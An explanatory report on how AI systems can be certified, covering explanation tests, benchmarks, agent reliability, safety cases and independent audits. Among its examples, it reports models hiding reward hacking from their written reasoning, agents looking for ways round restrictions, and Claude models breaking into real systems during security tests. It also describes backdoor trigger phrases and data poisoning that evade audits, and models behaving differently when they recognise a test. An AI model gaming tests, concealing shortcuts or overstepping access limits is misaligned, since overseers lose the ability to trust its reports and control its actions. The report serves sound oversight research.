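ISO/IEC 12792 defines transparency in terms of stakeholders receiving relevant information. A recruiter can receive a 300-page manual and understand none of it, so a certifier who wants to claim more has to test users. For the hiring software, such a test could work like this:

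1. The testers recruit 60 recruiters who have never used the software, and give them the instructions that customers get.
2. Each recruiter answers questions about the instructions. May they use the software on a handwritten form? If it is 64% confident in each of 100 answers, about how many will be wrong?
3. Each recruiter then uses the software on a set of applications. Some lie outside the operating domain, and the testers have planted errors in others.
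4. A recruiter passes by answering the safety questions correctly, setting aside the unsuitable applications and catching most of the errors.

If the certifier requires more than 80% of all such users to pass, at least 54 of the 60 tested must pass to show this at the 5% significance level. The testers should count recruiters rather than answers, because one person's answers are not independent of each other. Testing a second group that has not seen the instructions would show how much people can work out by common sense. The testers should use the instructions in the form that customers will see, because the format affects how well people understand them. *MetaGAI* cites research in which interactive model cards helped users understand a model's behaviour.

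### Fidelity and stability

Some systems also explain individual answers. A common form is an attribution, which estimates how much each input feature contributed to the answer. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes.

Suppose the hiring software gives 0.3 points for each year of experience and 1 point for a diploma. The average applicant has four years of experience, and half have a diploma, so the average score is 1.7. An applicant with nine years of experience and a diploma scores 3.7. The correct attribution gives 0.3 × (9 − 4) = 1.5 points to experience and 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 points to the diploma.

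These shares, known as Shapley values, always add up to the difference from the average, which is 2 points here. But an explanation that swapped the two shares would also add up to 2. A better test is to replace one feature with its average value and see how far the score falls. With average experience, the score falls by 1.5 points, as the correct explanation predicts, rather than the 0.5 predicted by the swapped one.

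For images, testers can grey out the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's confidence drops faster than when they grey out others. This test is less reliable because the altered images are unlike the images the model was trained on, so the grey patches themselves may lower its confidence.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Testers make many small changes to the input, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input each time, and report one of the highest ratios. If one extra month of experience changes the main reason for a rejection from "experience" to "diploma", the applicant learns little from the explanation. Stability alone is not enough, because software that displayed "experience" as the reason for every decision would be perfectly stable but often wrong.

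Plausible explanations can mislead developers as well as users. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have met developers who trusted a model too much because an explanation method showed it focusing on the centre of an object. Schweighofer and colleagues also warn against using explanations to show users how far to trust an answer. A heat map for a melanoma detector may highlight the mole whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so a tested confidence score would help a doctor more.

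### Why tests of answers can miss a hidden rule

Shakhovska and colleagues argue that certifying a system's predictions cannot replace certifying its explanations. Suppose two versions of the hiring software are identical, except that version B adds 8 points to any application containing a certain phrase. If no test application contains the phrase, both versions give the same answers on the test, so their accuracy, calibration, conformal coverage and any other statistic calculated from those answers are also the same. Once version B is in use, anyone who knows the phrase can get a high score by including it.

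One such pair of models was built with an extra input that was always zero during testing. When that input became active, the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 41%, compared with 82% for the other model. An approximate version of the result has also been proved for inputs that vary slightly during testing. In a simulation of that case, the models' coverage differed by less than half a percentage point, but their explanations still differed clearly.

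The proof covers only tests that use cases like those in the test set. A tester who can send other inputs might find the hidden rule without seeing inside the model. A single query is enough if there is only one extra input to try, but trying every possible phrase is infeasible, so access to the model's internal weights remains valuable.

### The proposed certificate

Shakhovska and colleagues propose a certificate with six entries:

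- whether the current conditions are inside, outside or on the edge of the range where the system is reliable
- the coverage of its predictions
- the calibration of the signal that warns when it leaves that range
- a lower bound on the fidelity of its explanations
- an upper bound on their instability
- what the system should do, such as answer or pass the case to a person

The certificate is valid only if coverage, fidelity and stability all meet their limits.

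Each of these three bounds could be wrong by chance, so the proposal divides a total error allowance α into α₁ for coverage, α₂ for fidelity and α₃ for stability. If the total is 5%, the parts might be 2%, 2% and 1%. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is then at most 5%, even if the errors are related. Dividing the allowance means that the test needs more cases. If the true coverage is 94% and the system should have an 80% chance of passing, showing that coverage is above 90% takes about 300 cases with the full 5% allowance and about 440 with an equal share of 1.67%.

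As with the Bonferroni correction, dividing the allowance makes sense if readers will rely on each printed bound, but is stricter than necessary for deciding whether to issue the certificate. The formula also uses α for the share of cases in which the predictions may miss the right answer. A certificate should state the two separately, for example as "at least 90% coverage, with 98% confidence".

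### What the experiments found

The main experiments used simple text classifiers. One set predicted which of 30,066 messages from Telegram channels reporting on war had been forwarded most. The researchers required coverage of at least 88% and a distance of at most 0.20 between the weights each model gave to text features and the weights in a reference model.

| Training messages | Month tested | Accuracy | Coverage | Distance | Result |
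|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | January | 87% | 95% | 0.13 | Pass |
| 2,400 | May | 65% | 82% | 0.18 | Fails on coverage |
| 300 | January | 72% | 91% | 0.33 | Fails on explanation |

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that each check catches failures that the other misses. They found the same pattern in 36,642 Reddit posts about the climate. But the distance could not have changed in response to new topics in May, because it depends on the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. And the model trained on 300 messages was right only 72% of the time, so a minimum accuracy requirement could have caught it without a test of explanations.

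The experiments also did not measure fidelity and stability separately. The paper defines measured fidelity as 1 minus the distance, so two of the three requirements depend on the same number. That number measures how far a model has moved from the reference, not whether an explanation is accurate. An accurate explanation of version B of the hiring software would reveal the weight on the secret phrase, which would lower its "fidelity" score.

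A distance of 0.20 can also correspond to a large change. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. Suppose the reference model uses only experience and ignores postcode, and a new version weights experience and postcode in the ratio 4 to 3. The cosine is 4/5, so the distance is exactly 0.20 and the new version passes.

A simulated attack in the study shows the same weakness. The attack planted a rare phrase in up to 80% of the heavily forwarded training messages, so the model learned to treat it as a sign of popularity. Adding the phrase to other messages then fooled the model 88% of the time, up from 28% without the planted phrase. Coverage stayed at 90%, and measured accuracy rose from 73% to 89%. The distance rose from 0.10 to 0.18, which would have been a useful warning to someone watching the trend, but it was still below the limit, so the model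 would have kept its certificate.

The method worked less well on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The distance was at or above the limit for every amount of training data and varied widely between runs. After the researchers planted a trigger phrase in 20% of one class of training messages, their attack succeeded 99% of the time, up from 39%. Neither coverage nor the explanations revealed the trigger, because the audit used only texts without it. Shakhovska and colleagues report this as a limit of their approach and say the explanation certificate is easiest to interpret for linear models and decision trees.

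### Judgement or measurement?

Schweighofer and colleagues classify robustness as a quantitative requirement, for which a certifier can set a threshold, and transparency as a qualitative one. Their auditors check the documentation for faults such as a missing change history or sections that nobody is responsible for. Schweighofer and colleagues also want developers to use explanation methods to find weaknesses and data leakage, but do not list a pass mark for explanations.

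The argument for judgement is that the right information depends on who needs it and why, and that a number can look more meaningful than it is, as the limit of 0.20 does. But two auditors may judge the same manual differently, and a provider cannot know in advance what will satisfy them. A well-written manual may also impress an auditor without helping users.

The experiments support TÜV AUSTRIA's position for explanations of complex models, at least for now, but it is too broad for transparency as a whole. Testers can count missing items, measure the share of users who understand a warning, and calculate exact attributions for linear models. A certifier can set thresholds for these and use judgement to decide which facts a particular deployer needs.

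### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users can read this reasoning without any special method and may assume it shows how the model reached its answer. It is faithful only if it includes the steps that determined the answer, and training can make it less faithful.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how this happened at Google. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report:

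| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs suggest, then silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, with about 459 at the end for every 112 at the start. In a similar run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model. At the end, the reasoning still revealed almost two-thirds of the shortcuts, so it was worth reading.

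Google does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gives this run as an example of why. But avoiding such penalties may not be enough, because *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect from a KL penalty, a common training method that discourages a model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With this penalty, a model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described solving the problem properly.

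Testers can plant shortcuts in tasks to measure how often a model takes one without mentioning it in its reasoning. They identify the shortcuts it took from its solutions alone, then check which ones appear in its reasoning. If the model takes 200 shortcuts and does not mention 20 of them in its reasoning, the omission rate is 10%, with a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound of about 14%. This bound applies only to shortcuts like the planted ones.

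A certificate should also state how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning, because a model with more control could more easily leave things out. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not exist yet. Some reasoning may also never appear in words. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" to work partly outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

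For a language model, the entries might be:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Training | No reward or penalty depended directly on the written reasoning |
| Planted shortcuts | 20 of 200 not mentioned (10%; at most 14% with 95% confidence) |
| Control over reasoning | Benchmark score, with the date and version of the test |
| Unwritten reasoning | The model does part of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read |
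| Not shown | Whether the reasoning reveals other kinds of shortcut |

The first entry needs an independent check because a provider could make this statement in good faith and be wrong, as Google's penalty was applied to the reasoning by accident. An auditor would have to examine the training code and logs to see which parts of the model's output affected its rewards.

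## What can be stated about general-purpose models and agents?

A tester can draw job applications or skin photographs at random because the provider has stated what the system is for. The provider of a general-purpose language model usually hasn't stated a specific use. One customer uses the model to translate contracts, another to plan meals, and others will find uses that nobody has listed. The tester therefore has no operating domain from which to draw a random sample, and a single accuracy figure has no clear meaning. If a model gets 98% of translations and 70% of tax questions right, its accuracy is about 95% for an office that sends it nine translations for every tax question, and 84% for one that sends equal numbers.

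Agents are even harder to test. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it completes only about 82% of 20-step tasks. Its success also depends on how the testers set up the test environment and on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, left agents out of its best-practice document on automated tests because of such complications, which other documents cover in more depth.

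A company can avoid much of this difficulty by claiming less. For example, an insurer that builds an assistant for insurance claims on a general-purpose model can define an operating domain for the assistant and test it like any other product. Statements about the model itself usually rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

### What a benchmark score estimates

NIST published two documents on benchmarks in early 2026. The first, AI 800-2, is a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March.

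The second, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), concerns the statistics. It separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different confidence intervals. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so benchmark accuracy is uncertain after one run, but more runs reduce that uncertainty towards zero. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions, and repeating the same questions does not reduce this second uncertainty.

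For example, a model might always be right on 120 of a benchmark's 200 questions and be right half the time on the other 80. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%. The variance within questions, the average of *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The variance of *p* between questions is 0.06. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the standard errors are:

- benchmark accuracy: √(0.10/(*nK*))
- generalized accuracy: √(0.06/*n* + 0.10/(*nK*))

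| Runs per question | 95% interval for benchmark accuracy | 95% interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% ± 4.4 points | 80% ± 5.5 points |
| 10 | 80% ± 1.4 points | 80% ± 3.7 points |
| Unlimited | Exactly 80% | 80% ± 3.4 points |

With one run, the simple formula from the hiring example gives 5.5 points. That is right for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, as NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, also explains. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who wants to know which model will do better on new questions needs the wider interval.

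Keller and colleagues also recommend a statistical method called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assumes that the logarithm of the odds of a right answer equals the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 1.4 would be right 80% of the time on a question of difficulty 0, and 60% of the time on a question of difficulty 1. The method usually assumes that the difficulties follow a normal distribution. If the assumptions hold, it gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do. It also estimates how hard each question is, which helps testers find faulty ones.

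The researchers applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mainly reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). The mixed model's accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. It also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly difficult for the language models.

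None of this makes up for the lack of an operating domain. Benchmark developers write or select the questions and rarely draw them at random from a defined population, so "all similar questions" is a population that the statistician imagines. A certificate can state generalized accuracy only on the assumption that the benchmark resembles a random sample from that population. It should describe the population clearly enough for deployers to compare it with their own work.

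### When 70% means two different things

An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might have a 30% chance of failing on each task, or it might fail on the same 30% of tasks every time. A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish these cases, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues.

| Measure | Failures fall at random | The same tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
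| Success rate in one run | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks that succeed in all five of five runs | 17% | 70% |
| Tasks that succeed in at least one of five runs | 99.8% | 70% |
| Tasks with different results in two runs | 42% | 0% |

The 17% is 0.7⁵. The last row shows that running each task twice is enough to distinguish the two extremes. Most systems will fall in between. NIST found that the 22 models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but their results on individual questions were more consistent for simple data tables than for logical arguments.

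The Princeton researchers consider random failures worse than failures on a fixed set of tasks, because a deployer can work around the fixed set, for example by giving those tasks to a person. That is right when nobody checks the results. But if a computer can check them, as it often can with software code, the deployer can run the agent again until it succeeds. Rerunning does not help if the agent has already done harm, such as paying a refund to the wrong customer.

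### Measuring an agent's reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to define twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
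| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, the ranking of successes above failures (AUROC), and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The group's March comment to NIST reported results for 14 models from more than 500 benchmark runs. The later conference paper covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as web research, and 26 airline customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data.

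Reliability, calculated as the average of the first three groups, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. There were moderate gains on τ-bench but hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but some were still sensitive to rewording. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

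The main finding is credible, but the overall score changed little partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues built it. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, which left little room for improvement. The τ-bench results also come from only 26 tasks, each run five times. For an agent that succeeds in 70% of runs, the 95% interval for its success rate on similar tasks would extend about 8 points to each side if failures fell at random, since all 130 runs would be independent. If the same tasks always failed, it would extend about 18 points, because the repeated runs would add no information. The researchers tested only one scaffold on each benchmark, and they used a language model to judge safety violations, so its errors could affect the results.

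For each task, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. With five runs, it is 1 if all succeed and 0.36 if four do. It is also 1 if all five fail, so a certificate that states consistency must state accuracy too. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would score about 0.33 on average with five runs per task, but only 0.16 with very many.

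The safety score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average so that the average doesn't hide rare disasters. For the same reason, a certificate should list serious violations separately, with an upper bound on their rate.

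An agent that acts alone has to be more consistent than one whose work a person checks. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as a supervised assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone. A certificate for an agent should therefore state which of these uses it covers.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

Models are also inconsistent on simple questions that they answer without tools. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

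The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they evidently had the necessary abilities but did not apply them every time.

Even a small error rate can cause a large drop in how often a model gets several answers in a row right. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right 88.5% of the time. Most of the errors (73%) involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

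The models would probably do better on a random sample of easy questions than these percentages suggest. The researchers began with widely shared examples of AI mistakes, and kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. The benchmark is good evidence that such failures still happen, but a deployer cannot use it to predict how many to expect in their own office.

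### Does the benchmark measure the ability it names?

A benchmark's answer key may contain mistakes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper on a well-known test of expert knowledge, cites an analysis that concluded about 30% of the test's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

The original τ-bench had similar problems. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. Without the faulty tasks, agents were more accurate and looked better calibrated, because the answer key no longer marked confident, correct answers as wrong.

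Even with a correct answer key, a benchmark score does not show that a model has the general ability the benchmark's name suggests. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls it "fundamentally misleading" to use tests of human ability as benchmarks for AI. A person who can translate Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone can almost certainly count coffee mugs, but a language model that can translate it may not be able to. The NIST results are consistent with this, since the difficulty that question writers assigned to the GPQA-Diamond questions was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

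This is a strong objection to using exam results as evidence of general competence, but the results still have value. If a model finds a serious security flaw in a program even once, that proves it can, which may be all a certifier needs to establish a dangerous ability. A claim that users can rely on a model needs evidence that it succeeds consistently.

Comparisons between models also depend on how the testers set up the benchmark. A review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), reports that the ranking of agents changes with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the judge. If agent A is better at booking flights and agent B at processing refunds, for example, a benchmark with more refund tasks would favour B. A certificate should name the benchmark, its version and the scaffold, and state the result for that benchmark only, such as "right on 84% of the questions in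 GPQA-Diamond" instead of "84% accurate in science".

Tests of a model's honesty or obedience are especially hard to validate, because the intended behaviour is harder to define than a correct answer in chemistry. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research organisation Transluce, describes a planned six-week study of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score).

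### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Models' written reasoning sometimes mentions the test and includes speculation about its purpose. If a model behaves well only during tests, the results will make it look safer than it is.

Agents can also do worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found this for all six models it compared in tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The tests measured how agents responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but its results improved substantially when it was told the test's correct purpose and got substantially worse when it was told a wrong one.

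For example, an agent might need a file in a restricted folder. It may look for a way around the restriction if it treats the task as a test of persistence, but it will probably stop if it treats the task as a test of whether it respects restrictions. Suppose it respects the restriction 65% of the time under the first interpretation and 95% under the second. It would score 80% if it used each interpretation in half of the cases, and 89% if it used the second in 80% of them. The score would depend on how the testers wrote the task as well as on the agent's usual behaviour.

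The experiment supports a causal effect on test results, but it does not prove that wrong guesses explain the whole gap between tests and real use. The situations were comparable but not identical, and all the evidence comes from one developer. Still, a certifier cannot assume that a safety score is too high or too low. Testers should measure the difference for each model, and the certificate should state how often the model mentioned being tested and what purpose it attributed to the test.

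OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists a method called deployment simulation that could reduce the problem of models recognising tests. According to TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026), OpenAI samples real conversations with models already in use and has the new model respond instead of the original one. The new model is less likely to recognise a test because the conversations look natural.

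Deployment simulation also partly solves the sampling problem. A random sample of last month's conversations represents everything users asked that month, so testers can calculate an ordinary confidence interval for the new model's failure rate on those requests. The result would not cover new uses of a more capable model. It would also be less reliable for agents, because a different action early in a task changes what follows, and the old records do not show what would have happened.

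### Safety cases

A certifier who cannot test everything a model might do can still require evidence that the model will not cause serious harm in a particular use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

A shop might use an agent to answer 100,000 refund requests a year, with the main claim that wrong refunds will cost no more than about €100,000 a year. The argument could be:

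1. **The agent rarely pays wrong refunds.** It paid none in 300 randomly drawn requests, so the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.
2. **No refund is large.** The payment system, which the agent cannot change, rejects any refund above €100.
3. **The total is therefore limited.** At most 1% of 100,000 requests leads to a wrong refund, which makes 1,000 refunds of up to €100 each.

The second claim does not depend on the model's abilities, on whether it recognises a test, or on what customers write. Engineers can check the limit directly in the payment system. Even if the first claim were wrong and every refund were a mistake, the loss could not exceed €10 million. Claims of this kind are very useful for general-purpose models, because it is often easier to restrict an agent's actions than to predict them.

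The argument covers only the harm in its main claim. The same agent could refuse refunds to customers who are entitled to them, or reveal customers' addresses, and each of these risks needs its own argument. The people who write the argument can also overlook a risk entirely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, developed new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

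OpenAI is working towards safety cases for training its models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears as models become more capable. The measures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, could supply some of the evidence. They include isolated environments for models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release.

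The main objection to safety cases is that a provider hoping to release a product chooses the claims and the evidence, and decides when the evidence is sufficient. The shop's agent might have paid no wrong refunds in 300 ordinary requests but several in a separate test with forged receipts. If the provider left out the second test, every statement in the safety case could be true and the conclusion still wrong. A numerical requirement fixed before testing leaves less room for selective reporting, although a provider can also choose a convenient benchmark.

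A certifier can make a biased argument harder to write by having the provider fix the main claim before testing, state which results would refute it, and list every relevant test, including those with bad results. Someone who gains nothing from the release should then build the strongest case they can against the claim. The evaluation group METR has done something similar by reviewing Anthropic's claims about the risks from its models. A reviewer of the refund agent might start by sending it forged receipts.

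## How can an independent body check the claims?

A reviewer who sends forged receipts to a refund agent is looking for weaknesses that the provider left out. To certify a measured claim, an independent body also needs a procedure that both sides accept before anyone knows the result. Suppose the provider of the hiring software claims that the software agrees with a panel of recruiters on more than 90% of applications, and a test laboratory has to check this.

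### Registering the claim

Before testing, the provider and the laboratory write down the claim, the test plan and the pass rule, including how they will treat unreadable files. They date the document and deposit a copy with a third party, such as a public register. If every laboratory has to register a test before starting it, a provider that fails at one laboratory cannot quietly try others until it passes by luck.

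Many claims are too vague to test. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove. The claim "our monitoring is effective", for example, can be tested only if the provider states which incidents it means, what share of them the monitoring catches, and how quickly. Some organisations will have to design such a test themselves. NIST has published a draft four-stage method for doing this, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

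### Is it the version that customers get?

If the provider hands over the software as a file, the laboratory can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the file. The hash is printed on the certificate, and customers can compare it with the hash of the file they receive. The file must include everything that affects the answers, such as the score an applicant needs and any standing instructions to a language model. One way to do this is to package the software in a container with everything it needs to run. NIST's *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* sets requirements for such containers, including for network access and reproducibility.

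Many providers run their software on their own servers and never release the file. In that case, the laboratory can buy access under a name the provider does not know and send the same applications to the test version and the customer version. By the zero-failure rule, 300 applications without a difference show with 95% confidence that the two versions disagree on less than 1% of applications. This works only if each version always gives the same answer to the same input. For a language model whose answers vary, the laboratory has to compare how often each answer occurs, which takes many more queries.

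### Why the cases must be new

The laboratory draws a random sample of applications that employers received after the provider finished the software. Recruiters judge the sampled applications without seeing the software's output.

Using the provider's own test data would be cheaper, but the software may have been trained on some of it. Suppose the software's true agreement rate is exactly 90%, which does not meet the requirement. In a test of 1,000 applications that are all new to it, it has about a 5% chance of passing. If 200 of them were in its training data and it has memorised the right answers, its expected score rises to 92% and its chance of passing to about 70%. A bigger test makes the problem worse, because with 10,000 applications and the same share memorised, the software would almost certainly pass.

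Test data can be compromised even if the software has never processed it, because, as Nessler and colleagues point out, engineers who know the test cases can design a system around them, perhaps without meaning to. A laboratory that has only the provider's data can confirm that the provider calculated its score correctly, and the certificate should claim no more than that.

Public benchmarks are even weaker, because anyone can train on their questions. Nessler and colleagues see them as a research tool for comparing training methods under fixed conditions. Such comparisons do not show that a particular model works in the real world. Nessler and colleagues let testers replace some fresh data with synthetic cases, but only with a precise mathematical justification for each application.

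### NIST's sequestered tests

A sequestered test set is one that the tester keeps from developers. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme built on such sets. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party that works with two kinds of volunteers. Data providers submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data.

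The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the tests use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. It will publish each model's name, dataset, task, metric and scores, with measures of uncertainty.

AITE has no pass marks, and NIST does not endorse the products it tests. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that a model's results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. AITE may be most useful to deployers who supply their own data. A hospital with 2,000 recent skin photographs could learn how several models perform on its own patients. A certifier using those results would have to exclude any model the hospital built, since its developers could have seen the answers.

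Sequestered test data also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer submits 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, to the same 1,000-case test, and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 91.8% on average. The developer never sees the test cases but can still choose the version that scored highest by chance. Testers can limit this by restricting the number of submissions and replacing the cases regularly.

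### Running the test, publishing it and allowing a retest

The laboratory should run the software on its own computers if it can. The provider can see every question sent to its server, so the laboratory should not reuse those test cases. The laboratory should also keep every output so that a second laboratory can recalculate the score.

The laboratory should publish the result and its known limits even if the software fails. Some details, such as the test cases or parts of the provider's design, may have to stay secret. The laboratory should then state in the report that it has left out details and whether the conclusion depends on them.

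A provider whose software fails the test may fairly object, for example, that the recruiters mislabelled some applications. The laboratory should then have other recruiters re-examine a random sample of all the labels. If they rechecked only the cases marked as software errors, corrections could only raise the score. A retest needs new applications, and the registered plan must divide the permitted risk of a false pass between the two tests, for example 2.5% each.

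### What each level of access can show

The laboratory can check the hiring software's agreement rate with nothing but queries. Other claims need more access:

| Access | What the tester can check | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Accuracy, calibration and coverage on fresh cases; resistance to the attacks tried | Training data; rules that only a secret phrase activates |
| Weights and training records | The exact version; formal proofs; stronger attacks; test cases in the training data; what training rewarded | Records the provider did not keep or hand over; how staff respond to problems |
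| Staff and internal logs | Incidents, abandoned tests, and whether monitoring works in practice | Whatever the provider withholds or fails to find |

The levels are cumulative. Some of the benefit comes from asking questions. Before testing GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI a list of questions about matters that could make the results misleading. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) states that the answers raised METR's confidence in the measured capabilities.

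Logs can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff discovered the set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

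An outside request for records thus exposed a gap in the company's own search before METR had analysed anything. An investigator who accepts a company's first selection of logs can miss important evidence. When outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked the Hugging Face platform, major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, according to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

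### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, with different levels of access. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a claim that is much harder to check than an agreement rate.

In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument, based partly on a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. With access to additional material, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and it considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research.

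The October review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

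The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

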